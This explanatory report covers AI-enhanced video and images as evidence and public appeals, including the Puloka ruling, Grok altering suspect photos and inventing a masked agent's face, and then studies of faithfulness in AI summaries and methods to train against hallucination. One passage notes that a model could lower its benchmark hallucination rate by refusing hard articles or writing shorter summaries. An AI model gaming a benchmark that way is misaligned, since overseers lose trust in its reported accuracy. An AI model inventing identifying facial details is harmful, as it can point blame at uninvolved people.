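In 2021 a fight at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, ended with three people dead, and prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with murder. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The blurred, low-resolution clip was already in evidence when the defence asked the King County Superior Court to also admit a sharper version. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence claimed the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation and then shooting in self-defence.

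Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, had made the sharper version with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that uses machine learning to enlarge and sharpen video, and then processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He did not know what videos it had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". He also acknowledged that he had no forensic training.

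The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in earlier cases. Fredericks said that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding new information and removing some of the original. Objects had changed shape and colour. The enhanced version also hid how the phone had compressed the video. Phones store some frames whole and rebuild others from neighbouring frames, so an analyst studying a small movement needs to know which kind of frame shows it.

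Washington courts assess new scientific techniques with a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case. As Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains, the defence had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method. The outcome depended heavily on which community the judge considered relevant. Film-makers widely use Topaz to make video look good, but forensic analysts need a picture that stays true to the recording.

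On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough held that forensic video analysts were the relevant community, and found that they had not peer-reviewed Topaz, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules Against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence*, the program had been on sale for about three years, yet Racherbaeumer could not say whether any forensic analysts used it. The defence offered no validation tests, no supporting publications and no appeal decisions approving such a video.

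McCullough also excluded the video under two of the state's rules of evidence. Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is much more likely to mislead or prejudice a jury than to inform it. McCullough wrote that the enhanced version "does not show with integrity what actually happened". He also feared a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the model worked, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The trial went ahead with the original clip. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June.

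The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but it has been influential. Resch wrote in *When AI Invents the Pixels* (January 2026) that no published US decision had approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. Newman reported in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (2024) that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually.

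In *Artificial . . . evidence?*, the law firm Duane Morris points out that Puloka's jury had a usable original and that the defence expert could not explain the software. It suggests that an enhancement might be more likely to be admitted if the court had no alternative and heard better testimony. Better testimony would help, but the lack of an alternative is a weaker reason. The less a recording shows, the more detail the software has to fill in, so courts would be most tempted to accept enhancements when they were least reliable.

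### Copied pixels and predicted pixels

Fredericks contrasted Topaz with enlargement methods that forensic analysts have used for decades. The simplest, nearest-neighbour enlargement, repeats the recorded pixels. Bilinear enlargement calculates each new pixel from the four nearest recorded ones, and bicubic enlargement uses 16. An AI enlarger also draws on patterns learned from its training images.

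Suppose a camera recorded two neighbouring pixels with brightness 2 and 8, and an analyst wants to double the width of the picture:

| Method | Possible result | Source of the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2, 2, 8, 8 | Copies of recorded pixels |
| Linear interpolation | 2, 3.5, 6.5, 8 | Weighted averages of recorded pixels |
| Learned enlarger | 1, 3, 9, 7 | Recorded pixels and patterns from other images |

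The learned result, which is invented for illustration, averages back to exactly 2 and 8, unlike the linear one. But this match does not show that the fine texture was really there.

The sixteenfold increase in pixels, which most accounts of the case mention, is therefore not the real problem. Nearest-neighbour enlargement by four in each direction also adds 15 pixels for every recorded one, but these are harmless because they repeat what the camera recorded.

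Fredericks relied on guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include US law-enforcement agencies. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) recommends nearest neighbour for measurements and for small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hand. But the method can mislead when an analyst uses it to show an object's shape. It can make a round tyre look jagged, for example, and bicubic enlargement may show the tyre's shape better.

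SWGDE urges caution with machine-learning enlargement because it can be hard to identify what the software did and to repeat it accurately. The guidance does not ban such tools or name any product. A developer could meet SWGDE's objection by fixing the model version, the settings and any random starting noise, so that another analyst would get the same picture. However, the program could still produce the same wrong digit every time. To show that its output is also accurate, someone would have to test it on footage like the evidence and compare the results with known originals.

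### Faces and lettering

A facial recognition system turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for known faces, such as police mugshots, and returns the closest candidates. It can return candidates even when the face in the search picture belongs to nobody, so a face that software has partly invented can lead police to a real person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts guidance on this risk, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), which describes a mugshot search using a picture from a security camera. The original picture brought up the right person's mugshot, although with a low score. After software enlarged and sharpened the picture, the mugshot no longer appeared among the candidates. The software had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth.

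Other examples use GFP-GAN, a face-restoration program. When the input is very poor, some of its faces are visibly distorted, which an examiner would at least notice. The guidance also warns that strangers may get high match scores and that the software's training can affect a person's apparent age or racial features.

Enhancement can also help a search by adding the right person to the list of candidates. NIST therefore allows it with "extreme caution", but anyone deciding whether a candidate is a possible match must compare that candidate with the unedited picture. The examples show that enhancement can change who a search finds, but not how often, because the guidance gives no error rates.

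AI enhancement can also alter lettering. In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. They described it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the picture showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the price, but the manager of the music store confirmed that the bass was a Fender, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). A police employee had used AI because the bass looked "too blurry", and the software had added the wrong logo. The police had the real guitar to check, but investigators trying to read the number plate of a car that has driven away can't compare the image with the real plate.

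High accuracy on single characters can also be misleading for number plates, because one wrong character can point to a different car. If hypothetical software got each character right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven characters of a plate right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

### Sharpened pictures of suspects and officers

After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a person of interest. Social media users asked AI tools, including xAI's chatbot Grok, to sharpen them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims* describes how Grok replaced a flag design on the person's shirt with a white patch of random shapes and changed the outline of the sunglasses. Another request produced an image of someone who looked like the Venezuelan politician Nicolás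 Maduro.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of the sharpened pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later edited the post to say that AI appeared to have enhanced the photograph. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that the picture showed a watch that was not in the original and an extra person in the background.

The false details mattered more after police arrested a suspect, when people compared the mugshot with the AI picture, noticed differences in the ears, mouth and face, and claimed that the FBI had caught the wrong man. Details invented by AI can make people doubt a correct identification, as well as support a wrong one.

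In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, and it produced a complete face. This was much harder than sharpening an image, since the video did not directly show the features under the mask. The picture spread with the name Steve Grove, and angry users targeted at least two men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither had any connection to the shooting.

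NPR could not establish where the name came from (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026), so it is unclear whether the picture caused the misidentification or only helped it spread. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details and can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone.

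Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Someone used AI to sharpen a frame from a video of the shooting. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that one agent in the resulting image had no head or hands, and that a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. AFP reported that Senator Dick Durbin displayed the image in a Senate speech.

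Some viewers thought the picture showed a gun in Pretti's hand. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) drew on a frame-by-frame review of the original videos, which established that an agent had already disarmed Pretti by then. Courts often use video to settle similar disputes about the position of one small object at one moment. People relied on the rest of the picture despite an error as easy to notice as a missing head.

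Some police forces have since changed their practice. In September 2026, the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, withdrew an AI-altered picture meant to help identify people connected to a break-in at a racetrack. Weston (2026) reported in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* that the office would stop using AI to enhance suspect photographs. The Auckland police already had an AI policy, which the employee who edited the guitar photograph had broken.

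### The proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, an expert who relies on AI must show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable. The rule does not clearly cover a witness who ran a program but knows nothing about how it works, such as a police officer who presents the result of a facial recognition search without being able to explain it.

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Public comments, which closed in February 2026, were mixed. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

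The committee then revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. Under the new version, the party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that showed a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether the training data suited the case, whether anyone had tested the system under similar conditions, and whether others could reproduce the output.

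Under this approach, unlike the *Frye* test, a generative enlarger could pass if it performed well enough in tests, even if nobody could explain exactly how it worked. But a low average error rate would not show whether it had drawn a particular digit or hand correctly.

Rule 707 would not have decided Puloka's case even in a federal court, because the defence called an expert. It would matter more when a witness with no technical knowledge presents an enhanced picture, but it would apply only if the judge treated the enhancement as equivalent to expert testimony.

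In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the revised draft for now. It planned to consult technology experts first, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* refers to a symposium scheduled for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another solution, in an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. The rule against hearsay generally prevents witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Bellin would extend that rule to statements by AI, with exceptions for evidence that courts should admit. His proposal fits a chatbot's claim about who committed a crime better than it fits a sharpened video, which a court might not regard as a statement.

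The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. A party who claimed that AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule could help against a secretly altered video, but a video whose maker discloses that AI enhanced it raises a question of reliability rather than authenticity.

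Lawyers can raise that question under existing rules. Courts usually admit a duplicate as readily as an original, and a party may present an enhanced clip as just another copy. Resch advises defence lawyers to reply that a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original, and that a clip with predicted detail does not. The party offering the clip would then have to justify it another way, for instance as expert evidence.

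### Investigative leads and proof

Investigators can still have good reason to process a picture. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* notes that processing can reveal information not readily apparent in the original and help an expert reach a conclusion. For example, brightening a dark frame may reveal a coat that the camera recorded but that was too dark to see.

Generative enhancement can be useful too if investigators treat the result as a lead to check. On the enlarged number plate discussed earlier, 0, 1 and 8 all fitted the blurred character. An investigator could look up all three plates and see which belonged to a car of the right make and colour. A single sharp picture of a 0 would hide the other two possibilities.

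Using an enhanced image in a public appeal is riskier than using it as a private lead, because thousands of people may see it without knowing which parts are real. Publishing the original beside it would at least let them compare the two.

Even a private lead can affect a trial if the police do not disclose how they got it. Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, warns that AI processing may never appear in a police report. Suppose an enhanced face leads police to a man who resembles it, and a witness then picks him out of a line-up. The identification would look like independent evidence, even though he may have been in the line-up only because he resembled a face that software had partly invented. The defence could not raise this possibility unless it knew about the enhancement.

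Resch therefore advises defence lawyers to ask for the original file with its metadata, the software version, the settings and any activity logs. They should also ask how many versions the operator made and why this one was chosen. An operator who tries ten settings and keeps the picture that best matches a suspect can produce misleading evidence without editing the image by hand.

SWGDE recommends having both the unprocessed and processed pictures available in court. If police have kept only the sharpened version, the defence cannot try another method or find out what the software added. SWGDE also advises preparing exhibits at a known magnification, because televisions and computer monitors often resize pictures automatically.

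## Summaries: measuring and training support in the document

A court can compare an enhanced video with the original clip, but people usually read a summary because they don't have time to read the document, so most of them never compare the two.

In December 2024, users of the BBC News app saw a false report on their iPhones that Luigi Mangione, who was under arrest over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. An Apple feature that condenses several notifications into one had generated the headline, which looked like the BBC's own work because it appeared next to the BBC's logo. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

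Chatbots made similar errors when summarising news. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) cites a study that found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries from GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Microsoft's Copilot and 34% from Google's Gemini. Those versions are now old, but the kinds of error have not changed.

### Five ways a summary can mislead

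In 2020, Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in summaries into two kinds, and researchers still use their terms. An intrinsic error misuses information from the document and so contradicts it, for example by swapping two people's roles. An extrinsic error adds information that the document does not contain, whether or not it is true.

Summaries can also mislead in subtler ways. They can widen a claim, so that a result about a few people seems to apply to everyone, or drop a qualification, such as a warning that a finding is uncertain. They can select facts so unevenly that the reader gets the wrong overall impression, even though each fact is correct.

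Here is an invented passage that a model might have to summarise:

> Sixty adults with mild insomnia took a herbal extract or a placebo for four weeks. Those who took the extract fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average, though the researchers caution that this may be due to chance. Total sleep did not change. Nine of the 30 people on the extract had headaches, compared with two of the 30 on the placebo.

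| Failure | Possible summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic error | Those who took the placebo fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. | The groups are the wrong way round |
| Extrinsic error | The extract, made from valerian, was tested for four weeks. | The passage does not name a plant |
| Widened claim | The extract helps people with insomnia fall asleep. | Thirty people with mild insomnia have become everyone with insomnia |
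| Dropped qualification | Those who took the extract fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average. | The warning about chance is missing |
| Skewed selection | Those who took the extract fell asleep sooner on average, though perhaps by chance. | The headaches and the unchanged total sleep are missing |

A faithful summary could be almost as short: "In a small four-week trial, people with mild insomnia who took the extract fell asleep slightly sooner, perhaps by chance, but slept no longer and had more headaches."

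Skewed selection is the hardest of these failures to define, because different omissions matter to different readers. Someone thinking of buying the extract needs to know about the headaches, while a researcher planning a larger trial may care more about the number of participants.

### How automatic checks work

Most automatic checks ask whether the document entails each claim in the summary. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, put this in practical terms: a claim is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A typical check has four steps:

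1. Split the summary into sentences or smaller claims. "They fell asleep sooner and had more headaches" becomes two claims.
2. Give an entailment model the document and one claim. The model estimates how likely it is that the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Count the claim as supported if the first probability is above a cutoff, often 0.5.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

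*Faithful by Design* (2026) applies a simple version to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for three audiences, and the researchers treated each sentence as one claim. If a summary had three sentences with support probabilities of 0.96, 0.81 and 0.34 (invented figures), two would pass and the summary would score 0.67. The researchers also averaged the probability of contradiction, which helps to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors. A high value suggests an intrinsic error. If the probabilities of support and contradiction are both low, the error is probably extrinsic.

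Splitting sentences into smaller claims shows which part of a sentence lacks support, but it makes the verdicts only slightly more accurate. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims for ten checkers, and no checker's average score changed by more than half a point out of 100.

The document may need splitting too. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that entailment models were trained on texts much shorter than a news article, so a checker called SummaC works sentence by sentence. This is a drawback for claims that rest on several sentences. In the passage about the extract, for example, the total of 60 participants and the split into groups of 30 appear in different places.

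Counting shared words would take fewer resources but be much less reliable. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large language models, includes a yes-or-no test with 1,250 summaries from the collection that Maynez and colleagues annotated. It notes that shared wording is a weaker clue in these summaries than in those of CNN and Daily Mail stories, because they reword their articles much more. The intrinsic error in the table also shows the problem, since nearly all its words come from the passage.

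Other checks, including the early QAGS and FEQA, generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. For the intrinsic error, a question might be "Who fell asleep 12 minutes sooner?" The answer is the placebo group in the summary but the extract group in the passage, so the check finds a mismatch.

Finding what the summary left out also requires questions written from the document, just as VHA uses questions written from original photographs. For example, the passage answers "Did the extract have side effects?" but the skewed summary doesn't. Someone still has to decide which questions matter, because even a good summary leaves most possible questions about a long document unanswered.

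An entailment check should catch the swapped groups and the valerian. Whether it catches the widened claim depends on how strictly the model treats scope. The sentence without its warning will probably pass, because the passage contains almost the same words. The skewed summary will also pass, because both of its statements have support.

### Benchmark results

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs one of the best-known public comparisons. Its current test, launched in late 2025, has 7,731 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance, education, technology, politics and sport. The longest are about 32,000 tokens long. Roughly half of the articles are simple, such as a personal account of panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a technical manual for a computer chip.

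Each model must summarise an article in no more than 20% of its length, using only information in the text and drawing no inferences. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Several models known for stronger reasoning did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer articles and for complex ones.

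All these models now have successors, and the leaderboard adds new models with a delay. In May 2026 it still had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others, according to CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026). The launch results are therefore better evidence about which documents cause problems than about which model to choose today.

Reasoning models do not always summarise less faithfully than other models. *FaithBench* (2025) added human annotations to summaries from Vectara's earlier leaderboard. A grading method called FaithJudge shows a language model such annotated examples before it judges new summaries. In results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%) and o3-mini (12.5%), hallucinated less than GPT-4o (15.9%), which does not reason at length before answering. The difference between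 Vectara's two groups may therefore come partly from the articles or from HHEM, rather than entirely from reasoning, which might lead models to infer things the article does not state.

HHEM produces every score on the main leaderboard, so its reliability matters. Vectara keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work, acknowledges that both specialised detectors and general language models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

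Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per summary or per sentence. Vectara counts whole summaries, while Ding and colleagues counted sentences when they put GPT-5's rate at about 6%. If each sentence had a 6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a five-sentence summary would have a 27% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27). A model could therefore lower its error rate per summary by writing shorter summaries, without making its sentences any more reliable.

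Refusals can also distort the comparison. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. To expose this, Vectara also publishes how often each model answers and how long its summaries are. Its list of the top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

### Errors in the human labels

Developers usually test a checker against summaries that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If the labels are wrong, a good checker can look worse than it is. Atasoy and colleagues looked for labelling errors in two collections of news summaries.

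SummEval contains 1,600 summaries. Three experts had scored each one for consistency with its article, and a summary counted as faithful only if all three gave it 5 out of 5. QAGS-C contains 235 summaries. Three annotators had judged each sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if a majority found even one sentence unfaithful. A borderline summary could easily pass under one of these rules and fail under the other.

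The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary, give a reason and quote any unsupported words. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the human label did not all agree, covering all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. On QAGS-C, their decisions changed 22 of the 235 labels, or about 9%. These label changes alone raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

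The true number of errors could be higher or lower. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a fluent explanation can persuade people that a harmless phrase is an error. They were also authors of the study, not independent experts. When they could not agree, a vote that included the two models' verdicts decided the case. But nobody reviewed the cases in which both models agreed with the label, so any mistake shared by the models and the label went unnoticed.

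An earlier review, cited by Si and colleagues, also found that 6.6% of the examples in two large collections of checking tasks had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. With this much uncertainty, a lead of one or two points on such a test is weak evidence that one checker is better than another. Reviewers who saw only the article and the summary, and no model's opinion, would give a more convincing estimate of the error rate.

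### Overgeneralised science

Scientific papers state many limits on their findings, such as who took part, for how long and at what dose. Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether ten language models keep these limits in their summaries. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900 summaries.

The researchers looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

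- **From particular to general:** a result about the people in a study becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **From past to present:** "did not result in" becomes "does not increase".
- **From finding to advice:** a result becomes a recommendation to do something.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already on certain other treatments. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim about safety.

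In the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of the originals had at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how often the summaries did, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
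| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people told not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but did not test that explanation. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

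A lower temperature, which means less randomness in the choice of each word, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change the temperature.

For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries from three models with ones that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio can sound larger than the difference it describes. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained broad conclusions, for instance, about 68% of the models' would have, a little over twice as many.

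The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so models might compare better with them.

The study counts changes in wording, and some do little harm. DeepSeek changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a summary about weight-loss surgery and cancer, which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader statement. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the document's own conclusion either way. That is a fair standard for faithfulness, but it means the percentages are not rates of harmful errors.

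Even so, the study measures something that ordinary hallucination scores can miss. On the FaithJudge poster, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all had hallucination rates of about 16%. When given a plain request to summarise the medical abstracts, they drew a broad conclusion in 65%, 40% and 89% of their summaries, respectively. The two tests used different documents and in some cases different versions of the models, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

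Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings encourages overgeneralisation, because raters may prefer confident and widely useful answers to cautious ones. Most of the newer models they tested did worse than the older ones, which fits this idea but does not prove it. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, at 41% with a plain request. All ten models are now out of date, so the figures do not show how common the problem is today.

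In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differed in how they interpreted unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A scientist may therefore use such a sentence as shorthand without realising that other readers will take it to mean something else.

A better instruction might name the details to keep. Vectara tells models to use only the passage, and Zahraei and colleagues similarly told models to report only what the document states. Neither instruction mentions tense, dose or the people studied. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers have their software add a hidden instruction to report scientific results in the past tense, though they did not test this instruction.

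### Training on marked errors

Instructions have limited effect, so some researchers retrain the models. Most unfaithful summaries have only a few wrong words. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) direct the training at those words.

Four small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every passage that was inconsistent with the source. This gave 64,219 summaries with no marked errors and 47,678 with at least one. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, made errors in 83% of its summaries of chats, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

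The simplest use of this data is to fine-tune a model on the clean summaries alone, which served as the baseline. Huang and colleagues compared it with three methods that also use the marked errors. One of them, unlikelihood training, has this loss:

L = −(1 − ε) Σ log p(x) for each word x in a clean summary,

L = −ε Σ log(1 − p(x)) for each marked word x in a flawed summary.

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to x, a token that may be a whole word or part of one, and ε sets how much the marked errors count. The first line makes the words of faithful summaries more likely, and the second makes the marked words less likely. Before weighting, the penalty is 2.30 for a marked word with a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.1.

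Gradient ascent, another of the methods, reverses the usual training signal by using the loss ε Σ log p(x) for the marked words. This loss falls without limit as p(x) approaches zero, so training keeps pushing down the probability of words that are already very unlikely. The unlikelihood penalty instead shrinks to zero. This difference probably explains why gradient ascent worked only when ε was about 0.01, and otherwise damaged the model until it could no longer write coherent text, while unlikelihood training still helped at 0.7.

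The last method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts some of the second copy's.

For Llama 3.1 8B on chats, the results were:

| Training | G-Eval (1 to 5) | AlignScore (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean summaries only | 4.58 | 0.900 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.64 | 0.918 |
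| Unlikelihood training | 4.75 | 0.918 |
| Task vector negation | 4.76 | 0.928 |

GPT-4o assigns the G-Eval scores and also marked the errors used for training. If it wrongly marks some kind of sentence as an error, the retrained model will learn to avoid such sentences and GPT-4o will give it a higher score. AlignScore comes from a separate model and also rose, which makes the gains more credible. The gains are still modest, and Huang and colleagues neither asked people to rate the summaries nor tested how accurately GPT-4o marked errors.

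In one chat, Pam tells Robert that she has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday and has no time to collect the balloons. Robert offers to help and asks her to text him the address of the shop. The baseline model wrote in its summary that Robert would provide the address, which is an intrinsic error. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that Robert asked for the address, but it left out Pam's reasons for needing help.

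### Preference pairs for small models

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) train on whole summaries instead of marked words. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase and are interested in small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, without sending confidential documents elsewhere.

The method starts with a good reference summary and corrupts a copy of it. A program finds the names, dates and other specific items, and a language model replaces them with false ones. The language model then rewrites one or more sentences and inserts unsupported information. The corrupted copy keeps roughly the same style as the original, because otherwise the model being trained could learn to prefer one style of writing over another without becoming more faithful.

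The researchers then train the model on each pair with DPO, using the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]),

where x is the document, y₁ the good summary and y₂ the corrupted one. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the model before training, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lakara and colleagues set β to 0.5. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the corrupted one, the loss falls to 0.41.

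They tested the method on four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and checked them against the document to produce a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. It also rated completeness from 1 to 5 by comparing the summary with the reference.

| Model size (parameters) | Faithfulness: untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO | Completeness: untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO |
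|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

DPO helped the smallest models most. In models with 3 billion parameters or more, it produced summaries no more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning on the reference summaries. A 3-billion-parameter model with no extra training was far more faithful than a 0.5-billion-parameter model after DPO, so an organisation with enough computing power would gain more from choosing a larger model than from using DPO.

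The kind of corruption also affected the score. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, swapping names and dates alone gave a score of 0.71, slightly below fine-tuning. Also adding unsupported material to one sentence raised the score to 0.77. Adding it to half or more of the sentences instead returned the score to 0.71, perhaps because heavily corrupted summaries are so easy to recognise that the model learns little from them. Using three corrupted summaries for each good one worked no better than using one.

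Preference pairs can also reduce faithfulness if they mark the wrong summary as better, as Zahraei and colleagues' experiments with Tulu 3 suggest.

### Checkers as rewards

A developer could also score each of the model's own summaries with an automatic checker and use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lakara and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which Roit and colleagues trained summarisers on feedback from an entailment model.

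This requires an accurate, cheap checker, because training may call it hundreds of thousands of times. FaithLens, which Si and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B, is a promising candidate. It averaged 86.4 out of 100 across 12 collections of checking tasks, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, so 100,000 checks would cost about $8 with FaithLens and $1,275 with GPT-5.2.

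Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train FaithLens itself, not a summariser. They first fine-tuned it on public examples with explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, after filtering out those with wrong labels, unhelpful explanations or little variety. In the second stage, each attempt could earn three points:

- one for the correct verdict on whether the document supported the claim
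- one if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B to the correct verdict
- one for following the required format

The original Llama model had an average score of 56.3. Fine-tuning raised it to 82.6, and reinforcement learning raised it to 86.4. The point for explanations made them clearer and slightly improved the verdicts; without it, the average was 85.7.

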